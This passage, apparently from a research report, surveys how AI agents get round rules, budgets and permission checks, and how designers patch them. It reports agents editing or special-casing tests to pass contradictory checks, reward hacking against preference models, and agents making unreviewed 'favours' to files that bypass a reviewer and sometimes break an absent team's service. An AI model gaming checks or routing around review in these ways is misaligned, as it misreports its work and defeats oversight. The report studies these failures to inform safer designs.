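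Restricting the search had little effect. In tests on three regulations, the researchers tried five strengths of a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version, a practical method related to the limit in Goldilocks' Law. Average recall was between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with 0.70 without the penalty. Making the model's word choice less random reduced recall to 0.57, but did so by making the plans less varied.

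The model was also poor at recognizing its own loopholes. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review its strategies, it flagged an average of only 37% as exploitative. It did better on exploits with explicit legal or ethical wording, but missed many that relied on ambiguous procedures or interactions between several institutions. Developers therefore could not rely on such a model to report loopholes their patches had missed. Refusals didn't help much either, because models often refused a direct request for loopholes but almost never refused to write a high-scoring plan, even when the plan used a loophole.

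Banning one way of cheating on programming tasks leaves others open. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks in which the automated tests contradicted the written specification. For example, a test might require the answer 3 when the specification implied 2. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass the tests only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true, or counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

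In one set of short programming tasks, every version of the instructions forbade agents from editing the tests. When the instructions gave little other guidance, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest version also told agents to stop if a test was wrong, explain the fault and not contort the code to pass. Cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The ban covered only one way to cheat, whereas the longer instruction covered what all the ways had in common, which was passing a test that the agent knew to be wrong. The longer instruction also told agents what to do instead, so this comparison can't show how much each of these two differences reduced cheating.

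On larger tasks that involved several files, stricter instructions reduced cheating much less. GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with looser instructions and 54% with stricter ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%.

Zhong and colleagues also changed what the agents could reach. Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. But it left the other methods open, and GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, since an agent can't aim for a wrong answer that it can't see. But agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, where looking at the tests is a legitimate way to learn what the code should do. These were models from 2025, and cheating rates may be very different now. However, MIRI reports that current models sometimes exploit gaps contrary to their instructions, which suggests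 that the problem remains.

### What a rule costs the agent

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, had much more success with narrow rules. They trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as "read a file before changing it" and "do not repeat a request that was just refused". A simple program checked every action, deducted points for violations and added points when the agent did what a rule required. Agents also earned points for completing the task. Agents rewarded only for completing the task broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the rule-based penalties and credits, almost every episode was free of violations, and task success stayed high.

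One possible explanation for the difference from SocioHack is that these rules cost the agent little. The price of a rule can be defined as

price = U(best route without the rule) − U(best harmless route the rule allows)

where U is the agent's score for a route, as before. Among the routes an agent knows, no harmful substitute can score higher than the best route without the rule. The price is therefore the most that the agent can gain by finding one.

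In the office, the commercial service scored 980. If free text-recognition software scores 970, the agent could gain at most 10 points by getting round the spending cap. If the free software scores 985, the agent would gain nothing. If there is no harmless way to finish and reporting failure scores nothing, the agent could gain 980 points. The same cap can therefore give the agent very different incentives to look for loopholes.

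Li and Shi's rules seem to have hindered the agent very little, since an agent that has to read a file before changing it can still change the file. SocioHack's patches hindered the model a lot because each one removed a plan that had just scored well. The training also gave a bonus for beating the previous record, so the model could not earn the full reward with a safer plan that scored lower.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Li and Shi call their rules "outcome-neutral", meaning that obeying them does not determine whether the task succeeds. But they also say that breaking such rules often makes an agent look more successful, as when a phone agent skips a bank's identity checks, so obeying them can put an agent at a disadvantage. On their controlled tasks, success stayed high after violations had almost disappeared, which suggests that obeying the rules did little to reduce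 success there. Their test on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, is less informative. Penalties cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, but the agents completed only 9.7% of tasks with penalties and 12.2% without. At such low rates, a substantial disadvantage from obeying the rules could go unnoticed.

In a further experiment, Li and Shi trained an airline customer-service agent with general rules, such as "confirm before calling", that had no bearing on whether it gave customers the right help. The agent soon stopped making the calls that might break a rule, and so stopped doing its job. Rules taken from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect, because the agent needed that information anyway. But even these rules did not raise the agent's average reward above what it achieved with no rules.

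The penalty for breaking a rule therefore has to reflect what the agent has learned to do. An agent that rarely succeeds loses little by doing nothing, which also avoids every penalty. In another of Li and Shi's tasks, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could write to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. Agents that learned from rewards alone never tried the right sequence, but after one demonstration they succeeded every time.

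Designers can therefore reduce what agents lose by following a rule if they make the permitted route easier to find. Li and Shi did so with a few demonstrations and credit for compliance. Penalties alone did not reliably produce agents that both obeyed the rules and completed the tasks.

They counted only violations of rules they had written, so a harmful substitute outside those rules would appear in their results as good behaviour. For example, an agent that learned not to delete a file might still overwrite it with blanks. The work also needs independent replication, because Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that make phone calls for customers, and because, according to the acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction.

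*ImpossibleBench* tests the other extreme, where an agent that obeys the specification cannot pass. Zhong and colleagues let agents that found a fault in the task request human help, which ended the task immediately. On the larger tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. All the methods of cheating were still available, but agents now had an honest way to finish. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate changed much less.

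The office could do the same by accepting "this cannot be done for $500" as a proper answer. But if it rewarded that answer too generously, the agent might give up on jobs it could have finished, much as the airline agent stopped making calls. Zhong and colleagues found that adding the option to say a task can't be done reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly.

### Whether the list of patches settles

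Eurisko's organisers ended the race by threatening to cancel the tournament. In principle, a patcher with more patience might eventually close every gap that an agent can find. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the term "evaluator–policy co-adaptation" for the process in which an agent exploits a score, people repair it and the agent adapts to the repair. SocioHack's longer runs followed this process for 100 rounds:

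| Regulation | Exploits found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that exploits and patches keep prompting each other without reaching a stable end. The last column complicates that conclusion, because nothing passed in the final round in four of the five cases. We can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the patches had finally blocked everything the model could think of, or whether a list of 40 or 50 prohibitions had left little room for honest plans too. Scores had also peaked long before the end, so many of the later exploits gained the model less than the early ones.

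In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried continual patching on two everyday tasks, replying to people in counselling and writing short stories. They started with a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score text. When they trained a language model on this score alone, the score kept rising, while quality on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

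The Dynalize method adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model examines 32 samples for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to the active list. Another model checks every response against the list, and the response loses half a point for each penalty that applies. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it.

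Dynalize was still adding penalties late in training, which stopped after 200 steps. In counselling, the pace barely slowed, with 11 penalties introduced in the first 100 steps and 9 in the next 100, the last at step 187. In creative writing, it slowed more, from 11 penalties to 4, with the last at step 180.

Several of the counselling penalties seem to describe one habit, giving explanations that nobody asked for. A penalty added at step 25 covered padding a simple activity with scientific background. Later ones covered clinical reasons for suggesting a tool (step 57), a short lecture on symptoms (step 102), an account of why a technique works (step 162) and a long explanation before a proposal (step 177). The counselling model seems to have moved to the nearest unblocked strategy after each penalty. But the model that writes the penalties may also have reworded penalties for the same behaviour,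 despite a check meant to reject duplicates. If so, the list grew partly because the descriptions were too narrow, even where the counselling model had not found anything new.

Patching still helped. Baldo and colleagues report that over the last part of training the counselling model averaged 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them, on a benchmark scored from 1 to 6. Creative writing averaged 60.8 out of 100 with the penalties and 56.0 without. Common habits became rarer, though some never disappeared, and several less common ones vanished within a few steps. An incomplete list can be useful when each remaining fault does little harm.

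The researchers also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of responses to its original training data of about 30,000 examples. In each pair, the better response triggered no penalties and the worse one triggered at least one. When they trained the language model with the new reward model, scores again rose while quality fell, but most of the bad habits were different. Some of that difference could be chance, since no two training runs are identical. But when Baldo and colleagues trained on whole conversations with the original reward model, some of the original habits returned. That makes it more likely that correcting the reward model had pushed the language model towards other faults in the score.

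Dynalize can only penalise a habit after it has appeared in several responses. That delay is acceptable for a counselling model that says "Okay" too often, because a few more training steps can correct it. But if an office agent sent confidential forms to an outside company, even the first time would cause the harm the rule was meant to prevent, so the delay would be unacceptable.

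## How a limit on one resource moves use to another

When one input to a job becomes scarce or expensive, whoever does the job tends to use more of the others. An office that wants to save money can therefore partly predict in advance what an agent will use instead. Economists measure how readily this happens with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If computing becomes 1% more expensive compared with labour, and the agent responds by using 1% more labour for each unit of computing, the elasticity is 1.

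Suppose the transcription job mixes computing with human typing, and C units of computing and L units of labour produce

output = √(C × L)

The job needs 100 units of output, so C × L has to be 10,000. Both inputs cost 1 per unit, so the cheapest way to reach that is 100 of each, for a total cost of 200.

Now suppose the price of computing doubles. Under this formula, the agent keeps its costs lowest by spending the same amount on each input, so it cuts computing to about 71 units and raises labour to about 141. It uses 29% less computing, but its total use rises from 200 units to 212. If the office instead caps computing at 50 units, the agent needs 200 units of labour, and total use rises to 250.

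The cap worked if the office wanted the agent to use less computing power, which fell by half, but not if it wanted to save money, because the job now costs 250 instead of 200. (The price rise costs the office 283 if a supplier charges it, but 212 if it is only a penalty in the agent's score.) To lower the bill, the office would have to limit total spending. With a cap of 150 on the two inputs together, the agent could produce at most 75 units, so it would have to leave a quarter of the work undone or ask for more money.

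The square root belongs to a family of formulas,

output = (½Cʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r)

in which the elasticity is 1/(1 − r). The square root is the limit as r approaches 0. The same job comes out very differently across the family:

| Elasticity | Computing and labour when computing costs twice as much | Computing and labour when computing is capped at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neither can replace the other) | 100 and 100 | The agent cannot finish |
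| 0.5 | 85 and 121 | The agent cannot finish |
| 1 (the square root) | 71 and 141 | 50 and 200 |
| 2 | 44 and 178 | 50 and 167 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0 and 200 | 50 and 150 |

The elasticity is 0 if every form needs both a machine scan and a clerk's signature. Labour and computing are perfect substitutes if a typist or a program can do any form alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, labour can replace some computing, but the amount needed rises steeply as computing falls. The agent needs 133 units of labour if it has 80 of computing, and 300 if it has 60. If it has only 50, no amount of labour is enough.

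A cap therefore hinders the agent least where substitution is easiest. Where substitution is hard, the cap does bind, but the agent then has the most to gain from using an input that the formula leaves out, such as another team's machines. An agent's elasticity can also change. An agent that has just learned how to hire typists online can replace computing more easily than it could the day before.

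### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

The office pays for both inputs in the formula, so it will at least see the bill. It may not notice when the agent uses something that nobody mentioned. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case mathematically.

In one model, a state of the world, s, lists the levels of the attributes people care about. People's true utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. The possible states are those with F(s) ≤ 0, where F also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same limited resources. The agent gets a proxy for U that covers only some of the attributes, and it changes the world to raise that proxy as far as it can.

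Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four may not add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, and the agent takes equally from diversity and well-being, neither of which can fall below 0:

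| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who checked halfway would conclude that the proxy was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the shared resource this freed to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be possible and would score higher, so the process could not have settled.

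Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result may not be bad, because the lowest level of an omitted attribute may be tolerable. Their second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, pursuing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns ensure this under some further conditions, mainly that an attribute's value per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

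The theorem assumes an agent that never stops improving its score, and it suggests that such an agent will use up resources its instructions leave out. An instruction to finish the forms while keeping the cloud bill low leaves out the other team's machines and the clerks' free evenings. But an agent given that instruction has nothing more to gain once the forms are done, so it would take the machines it needed and leave the rest. The theorem fits better if the office asks for as many forms as possible, or for the lowest possible bill.

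One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to require the agent to hold every attribute that the proxy omits at its starting level, so that any gain in the proxy is also a real gain. They concede that this is hard to implement when nobody can list what the agent should leave alone. It can also prevent any progress. If diversity and well-being are fixed at 7, for example, revenue and engagement cannot rise above 1.

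The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the designers check the state of the world and reward the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the true value gained per unit of resource. In the example, an attribute at level x has a sensitivity of 1/(2x). Revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes with 0.07, so the designers are right to reward revenue and engagement at first. When all four attributes reach level 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.

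This works only if the agent never wastes resources, moves slowly enough between reviews and lets the designers change its goal. Without the first condition, an agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. The designers also have to know how sensitive each attribute is. If they do, the best approach is to combine the two remedies by rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes, holding the others fixed, and repeating. In the example, trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5, and then trading engagement against well-being brings those to 5 as well, which gives the highest possible value of 20.

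### Four ways to limit the quantity that matters

The office doesn't have to list everything it values if it can find a limit that covers the likely substitutes. It has at least four kinds to choose from:

| Limit | What it closes | Conversion rates it needs | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cap on each resource | Overuse of any listed resource | None | Unlisted resources, and spare room under the other caps |
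| A cap on a weighted total | Shifts among listed resources, if the weights are right | One for each resource | Unlisted resources, and those with too low a weight |
| A cap on a common input, such as money or energy | Every route that uses the input, including routes nobody foresaw | None, if prices or meters already do the conversion | Use that is free, borrowed, delegated or paid for later |
| A penalty on resources left under the agent's control | Stockpiling of machines, credits or accounts | A value for each thing the agent keeps | Anything the agent uses up or hands over before the count |

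Separate caps of 100 on computing and 100 on labour fit the original plan exactly. If a fault leaves only 80 units of computing available, the agent could still finish by using 125 units of labour. The office would hardly mind a total of 205 instead of 200, but the cap on labour would prevent this. Raising both caps to 125 would allow the substitution, but would also let the agent use 250 units in total. The office has to choose between blocking some harmless substitutes and leaving room for waste.

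A weighted total avoids that choice, but the agent will respond to a wrong weight as it would to a change in price. If the office counts each unit of labour as half a unit, an agent that minimises the official count will use about 71 units of computing and 141 of labour, just as it did when computing doubled in price. The official count is then 141 but the job costs 212, so the wrong weight has undone part of the benefit of counting everything.

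Prices measure different resources in the same unit, so a cap on everything the office pays for the job covers the typists, rival cloud companies and the program that can't read handwriting, without naming any of them. The cap misses free trials, use of the other team's machines, charges billed next month, and money that a subagent spends from its own account.

Better bookkeeping can narrow these gaps. The office could charge the agent rent for borrowed machines, count a subagent's spending towards the budget of the agent that created it, and record a cost when the agent commits to it instead of when the bill arrives. But somebody still has to notice the use, and there is no invoice when a colleague in another department does the agent a favour.

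If the office wanted to limit computing power, energy would be a better common input to measure. An electricity meter counts the energy a borrowed machine uses, provided it covers the room where that machine stands. Typists use little electricity, so the meter would suit a limit on computing but not an effort to save money. For machines in a cloud company's building, the office would need the company to report their energy use.

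A penalty on what the agent keeps answers a different worry, that it will finish the forms and still hold accounts, credits and rented machines that it could use for something else. Suppose the office deducts one point for each unit of computing the agent has left at the end. An agent with 40 spare units can avoid the deduction by running pointless jobs until they are gone, or by giving them to a subagent that will act for it later. It could also command 1,000 machines all week and release them a minute before the count. The office could charge for the most the agent holds at any moment, which would deal with the last of these and with the pointless jobs, but it would still have to put a value on each kind of holding. (Attainable utility, a measure of how well the agent could do at other objectives, is one way to avoid a list.)

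### What agents on a budget do

Researchers have tested language-model agents with budgets on tokens, tool calls or steps. Most of these budgets limit one resource and leave others unlimited, so the tests can show whether agents use more of the others instead.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents run errands by writing Python code. They trained a separate agent for each kind of budget:

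- A step budget counts each block of code as one step, however many calls to the apps it contains. Reasoning tokens are free.
- A call budget counts every call, including those that look up documentation. Reasoning, plain code and extra steps are free.
- A token budget counts everything the agent writes, including its reasoning. The task description and the apps' replies are free.

Agents trained with budget-based rewards made more calls per step when they had fewer steps. Among the larger model's runs that finished within budget, agents trained with three different rewards of this kind made around 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step whatever its budget. All of the agents had instructions to combine calls where possible, so they did not have to discover this substitute for extra steps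 themselves.

The shift in the ratio doesn't mean that total calls rose. Ten steps at 1.9 calls each is only 19 calls, and Lamb and colleagues don't report total calls or tokens under a step budget. They also limited reasoning separately, to 768 tokens for the larger model, which restricted another substitute. When they put the budget on calls instead, the number of calls depended much more on task difficulty than on the budget. A likely reason is that the agent has no substitute for calls when, for example, it needs to fetch ten records.

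Under a step budget, the agents gave up, among other things, the chance to check their work. The general instructions told them to write small pieces of code and make sure everything worked before changing anything irreversibly, but the step-budget instructions warned them that making one call per step would waste the budget. In one training run, an agent with two of its 15 steps left reasoned, "I can batch multiple delete calls in one step." Lamb and colleagues offer this as an example of good planning, and the deletions may well have been correct. But a mistake in the first would have been harder to catch before the rest went through. A step budget doesn't penalise an agent for being less careful, so the agent can save steps by checking less.

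Counting each query separately can stop an agent from getting around a search limit by batching queries. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave web-search agents one budget for search queries and another for pages read. An agent may send several queries at once, but each one uses up a unit of the query budget.

The researchers set no token budget for a task as a whole, though they did cap the model's thinking (at 1,024 tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the length of what it could generate. They added the cost of tokens to the cost of the calls to get one figure in money, in effect a weighted total that they used for measurement instead of as a limit. They also tested Budget Tracker, a block of text added after each tool's response that shows the agent how much it has used and how much remains. The results below are for Gemini 2.5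 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web research. The researchers price each query or page at 0.1 cents, and subtracting that from the total gives the spending on tokens:

| Units allowed per tool | Queries | Pages read | Token spending (cents) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 8.3 | 12.6% |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 6.5 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 4.4 | 10.3% |
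| 10, with Budget Tracker | 8.48 | 1.09 | 5.8 | 12.8% |

Without the tracker, cutting the allowance from 100 calls to 10 nearly halved both the calls made and the tokens used, so the two behaved more like complements than substitutes. If the agent thought more to make up for the lost searches, the increase was too small to show, though the cap on thinking limited how much it could. Liu and colleagues describe the two resources as coupled, because an agent has to process whatever its calls return.

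With the tracker and the same allowance of 10, the agent read nearly twice as many pages. Its calls rose by 13%, but its token use rose by about a third. A page and a query each count as one unit, but the agent may receive up to 150,000 characters from a page, while a query returns ten short results. A limit on the number of calls therefore does not stop the agent from making calls that use more tokens. Here the shift probably helped, since accuracy rose and the total cost was still 31% lower than with an allowance of 100.

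Simulated customer-service conversations in a shop provide a clearer case of one resource falling while another rose. With a single cap of 10 calls across all tools, the tracker reduced the average number of calls from 6.29 to 5.38, but the average cost rose from 2.64 to 2.72 cents. Fewer calls can't have cost more at the same prices, so spending on tokens must have risen. Liu and colleagues give no token counts for these runs. The increase is small, and part of it may come from the tracker's own text or from longer conversations in the additional cases that the agent resolved (its average success rate rose from 47.8% to 55.5%). In a test on software repairs with a cap of 50 calls, the number of calls was almost unchanged and token costs rose by 2%.

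Training can reduce tool calls much further. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, rewarded correct answers more highly when the model reached them with fewer tool calls, and report large reductions at similar accuracy. Their reward does not count tokens, so a model could replace a call with a longer chain of reasoning without lowering its score. Fewer calls are therefore not evidence that total resource use fell.

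Use can also move between tasks that share a budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a model six problems and one budget for all of them. Without tools, the budget counts output tokens. With tools, it counts problem-solving actions but not routine file operations or commands for switching between problems. Each budget is set at 20% or 80% of what the model used when it had no limit.

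They then used each model's results on each problem alone to calculate how many problems it could have solved with a perfect division of the same budget. Across 72 combinations of model, subject, setting and budget, this figure was higher than the model's actual score in 71 and equal in one. With the tighter budgets, models most often missed problems they would have solved under the perfect division because they had spent the budget on other problems. With the looser token budgets, three of the six models would have done better with a fixed sixth of the budget for each problem. A shared total is more flexible than separate caps, but the flexibility helps little if the agent divides the total badly. These scores can't show whether saving actions led models to write more tokens.

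Shared limits cause a related problem in training. If an agent has to meet its budgets only on average, it can overspend on tasks with tight budgets and make up for it on tasks with generous ones. Lamb and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting a separate target for each budget size, under which the agent should exceed its budget in no more than 5% of runs. They raised the penalty for overspending at any size where the agent missed the target. But they also capped the penalty so that a success over budget would never score below a failure within budget, which means the agent isn't guaranteed to meet the target.

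Before this training, the larger model stayed within its stated token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Deducting a point for any overspending generally produced the best compliance, but the rate of success within budget was then an average of 6 percentage points below that of the best method. The gap was 3.3 points when overspending earned nothing. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an outside cutoff.

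Neither they nor Liu and colleagues studied how an agent manages budgets for several kinds of resource at once, such as tokens and tool calls, and both leave this for future work. The office's harder cases also remain untested, because these experiments did not let agents use another team's machines, use a subagent with its own account or incur a bill due next month.

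## Limiting actions by their effect and by authorisation

The budget experiments limited things that are easy to count, such as steps and tool calls. The office must also decide whether its $500 limit applies to a tool, to the thing the tool affects, or to the agent's *authority*, which is everything the agent has permission to do.

### Tools, objects and authority

Suppose the agent has separate tools for purchases, subscriptions and transfers, all drawing on the same office account, and the office caps the purchase tool at $500. Over three days, the agent buys $450 of cloud computing, subscribes to a text-recognition program for $200 and transfers $300 to another team for the use of its machines. It has spent $950, but only $450 of that went through the capped tool.

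If the cap applies to the account instead, the bank refuses both the subscription, which would bring the total to $650, and the transfer, which would bring it to $750. Nobody at the office has to foresee either one. The cap also covers any payment tool installed later, as long as it draws on the same account. Security engineers use the word *object* for whatever a rule protects in this way, such as an account or a file.

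A cap on the account doesn't stop the agent from using a second account or signing a contract that commits the office to pay next year. To close those routes, the office has to limit the agent's authority so that it can draw on only one account and can't open others or sign anything.

| Route | Cap on the purchase tool | Cap on the account | Cap on the account, plus limited authority |
|---|---|---|---|
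| Buy computing with the purchase tool | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Take out a subscription | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Transfer money to another team | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Open a second account in the office's name | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Sign a contract that bills next year | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Ask a colleague to pay from another budget | Missed | Missed | Missed |

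A limit on a tool is weakest where other tools can produce the same effect. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *WeaveBench* that an agent that could only type commands, and could not see the screen, did as well on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks designed for agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard. It matched the accuracy of a screen-using agent built on the same model and took half as many steps. Taking away an agent's mouse would therefore barely limit what it could change in these tasks if it could still type commands.

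Tools are not always interchangeable. Li and colleagues designed 114 tasks to need both the screen and typed commands, and agents with only one of these passed at most 3.5% of them. The best agent with both passed 35.1% in the same software. So withholding a tool may stop a job completely or make almost no difference, depending on the job.

In *Rebuild Dossier*, Fawcett (2026) corrects a mistake of this kind in his own work. His software makes coding agents follow a fixed procedure when they rebuild an application, and he had called its checks impossible to bypass. He withdraws that claim in a correction notice, because the checks in his experiments watched only two named file-editing tools and missed changes made to the same files by other means. This is one independent researcher's account of one program, but the mistake is easy to repeat because the most convenient way to write a rule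 is to name a tool.

### Two principles from computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) discusses how to stop people on a shared computer from reading or changing each other's files. Two of its design principles apply directly to substitute routes. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses any access that nobody has allowed.

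Complete mediation is the reason to put the cap on the account, which every payment tool has to go through, whatever the tool is called. The bank also has to check every payment. If it approved the agent on Monday and relied on that approval all week, it would keep paying after the office withdrew permission on Tuesday. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

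Their argument for fail-safe defaults is about the effects of mistakes. If the office forgets to permit something harmless, people soon notice that the agent can't do it, but if the office forgets to ban something harmful, perhaps nobody notices that the agent can. Fawcett's correction notice gives an example of the second kind. In the version he released to the public, one check crashed every time it ran and the surrounding software let the agent carry on, so the rule had no effect until he found the fault. Had the software stopped the agent whenever the check crashed, no agent could have got any work done, and he would probably have found the fault much sooner.

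An *allow-list* applies the same principle to an agent's actions by permitting only those on the list. It can block a substitute that nobody foresaw because nobody has to describe the substitute in advance. Suppose an agent can take 200 actions, of which 40 are harmful. A careful list of bans covers 36 of the 40 and leaves four open, which is enough for an agent that searches for gaps. An allow-list of 60 harmless actions leaves no harmful ones open. If the agent then learns 50 new actions, ten of them harmful, the list of bans leaves 14 harmful actions open and the allow-list still leaves none.

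But the allow-list blocks 100 harmless actions at the start and 140 after the agent learns the new ones. Its entries also have to be narrow, as Yudkowsky's permitted strategies do.

### What enforcement costs in harmless work

The office could estimate how much legitimate work an allow-list would block before switching it on. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for rules in general. A language model writes rules for an agent from records of its past runs, and ordinary software then refuses any action that breaks one. In an early trial in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model was given only failed runs, and the rule it wrote would also have wrongly blocked 61.4% of the successful ones.

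Zhao and colleagues then showed the model both kinds of run and replayed each proposed rule against the records. They accepted a rule only if it would have blocked an action in at least 30% of the failed runs and blocked no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect, with a stricter limit of 10% for successful runs. The office could replay last month's jobs in the same way and count the steps that its allow-list would have refused. The count would leave out harmless actions that the agent had not yet needed to take, which are the harmless actions an allow-list is most likely to block.

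The same experiments show why enforcing a rule with software can be worthwhile. ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory in which an agent can ruin an experiment by, for example, selecting the substance it wants to measure before it selects the thermometer. Agents given written rules broke them in 70% of runs, the same rate as agents without them. In WebShop, the rates were 39% with written rules and 40% without. When software enforced the rules, violations fell to 0% in ScienceWorld and 1% in WebShop, and scores rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points respectively.

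Unlike the office's cap, these rules helped the agent, so it had no reason to look for a substitute. Zhao and colleagues also say that their guarantee covers only the rule as written, and that failures outside it remain possible.

Enforcement can also reduce how often agents complete their tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested two earlier systems that check an agent's actions as it works, AgentSpec and OntoGuard. On simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 34% of the time with AgentSpec and 30% with OntoGuard, compared with 85% for an ordinary agent. In the shop, the agent with AgentSpec completed none of the 100 tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 12. Some of the difference may come from how well each system suited the tests, which its designers did not choose. Even so, an office would soon turn off checks that stopped its agent from finishing jobs.

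### What a check on each action can miss

A check on the account protects only the account. If the agent uploads the forms to a free service that keeps a copy of everything, the office loses no money, so the check detects nothing. The office can also guard the forms, its passwords, its reputation and the other team's machines, but this is another list, and somebody could leave something out. It is still shorter than a list of harmful actions, because an office has far fewer things worth protecting than an agent has ways to damage them.

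Several permitted steps can also add up to something the office would not have permitted. Suppose a manager has to approve any payment over $100, and the agent makes nine payments of $95. It has spent $855 without approval, although each payment was within the rules. This case is easy to fix, because the check can keep a running total.

Information is harder to add up. Suppose the agent is allowed to read the forms and publish progress reports. If it puts a detail from a form into a report, both the reading and the publishing were permitted. To prevent this, the office would have to track information from the forms into everything the agent writes, and decide whether "4,000 forms done, mostly from Leeds" reveals too much. The AI in Soares's story about a biology laboratory similarly got its long request past reviewers by making it as a series of requests that each looked acceptable.

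The last route in the table, asking a colleague to pay, is even harder to close, because the agent only asks and the colleague uses authority that the office granted for good reasons.

### When another agent does the work

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied this with FavorBench, a test in which two AI agents work on separate tasks in the same small codebase. Each agent owns some of the files, and the platform stops it from changing any others. An agent that needs a change to the other's file must ask a reviewer, which approves only changes that harm nobody. The agents do not share a reward, and their instructions do not tell them to help each other.

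Each run has 12 tasks. The reviewer is available for the first two and unavailable for the other ten, so the agent whose task depends on the other agent's file cannot proceed alone. The file's owner can still make the change itself, and Choudhury and colleagues call it a *favour* when the owner does so without review. Some tasks include a trap, where the obvious change breaks a service belonging to a third team that is not there to object. There is always a safe way to help.

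Let W(a) be the set of files that action a changes, and let T be the set of files the agent needs to change for its own task. The platform permits a if the agent owns every file in W(a). A favour changes a file outside T that another agent's task needs changed. It still satisfies the ownership rule, because ownership does not depend on whom the change is for.

The researchers tested four models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5.5, each working with a copy of itself. Agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs. They did favours on 46.9% of the tasks without a reviewer and refused outright on only 1.4%. In about half of the favours, the owner volunteered after seeing a request the other agent had addressed to the reviewer.

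On trap tasks, 43.7% of favours harmed the absent team. In the version where the first two tasks had contained no traps, the rate was 75.2% for Gemini and 0% for Claude, which usually found the safe alternative. But Claude was no stricter about review in general. When Choudhury and colleagues adapted CooperBench, a test based on real software projects, Claude did favours on 89% of tasks, the highest rate of the four models.

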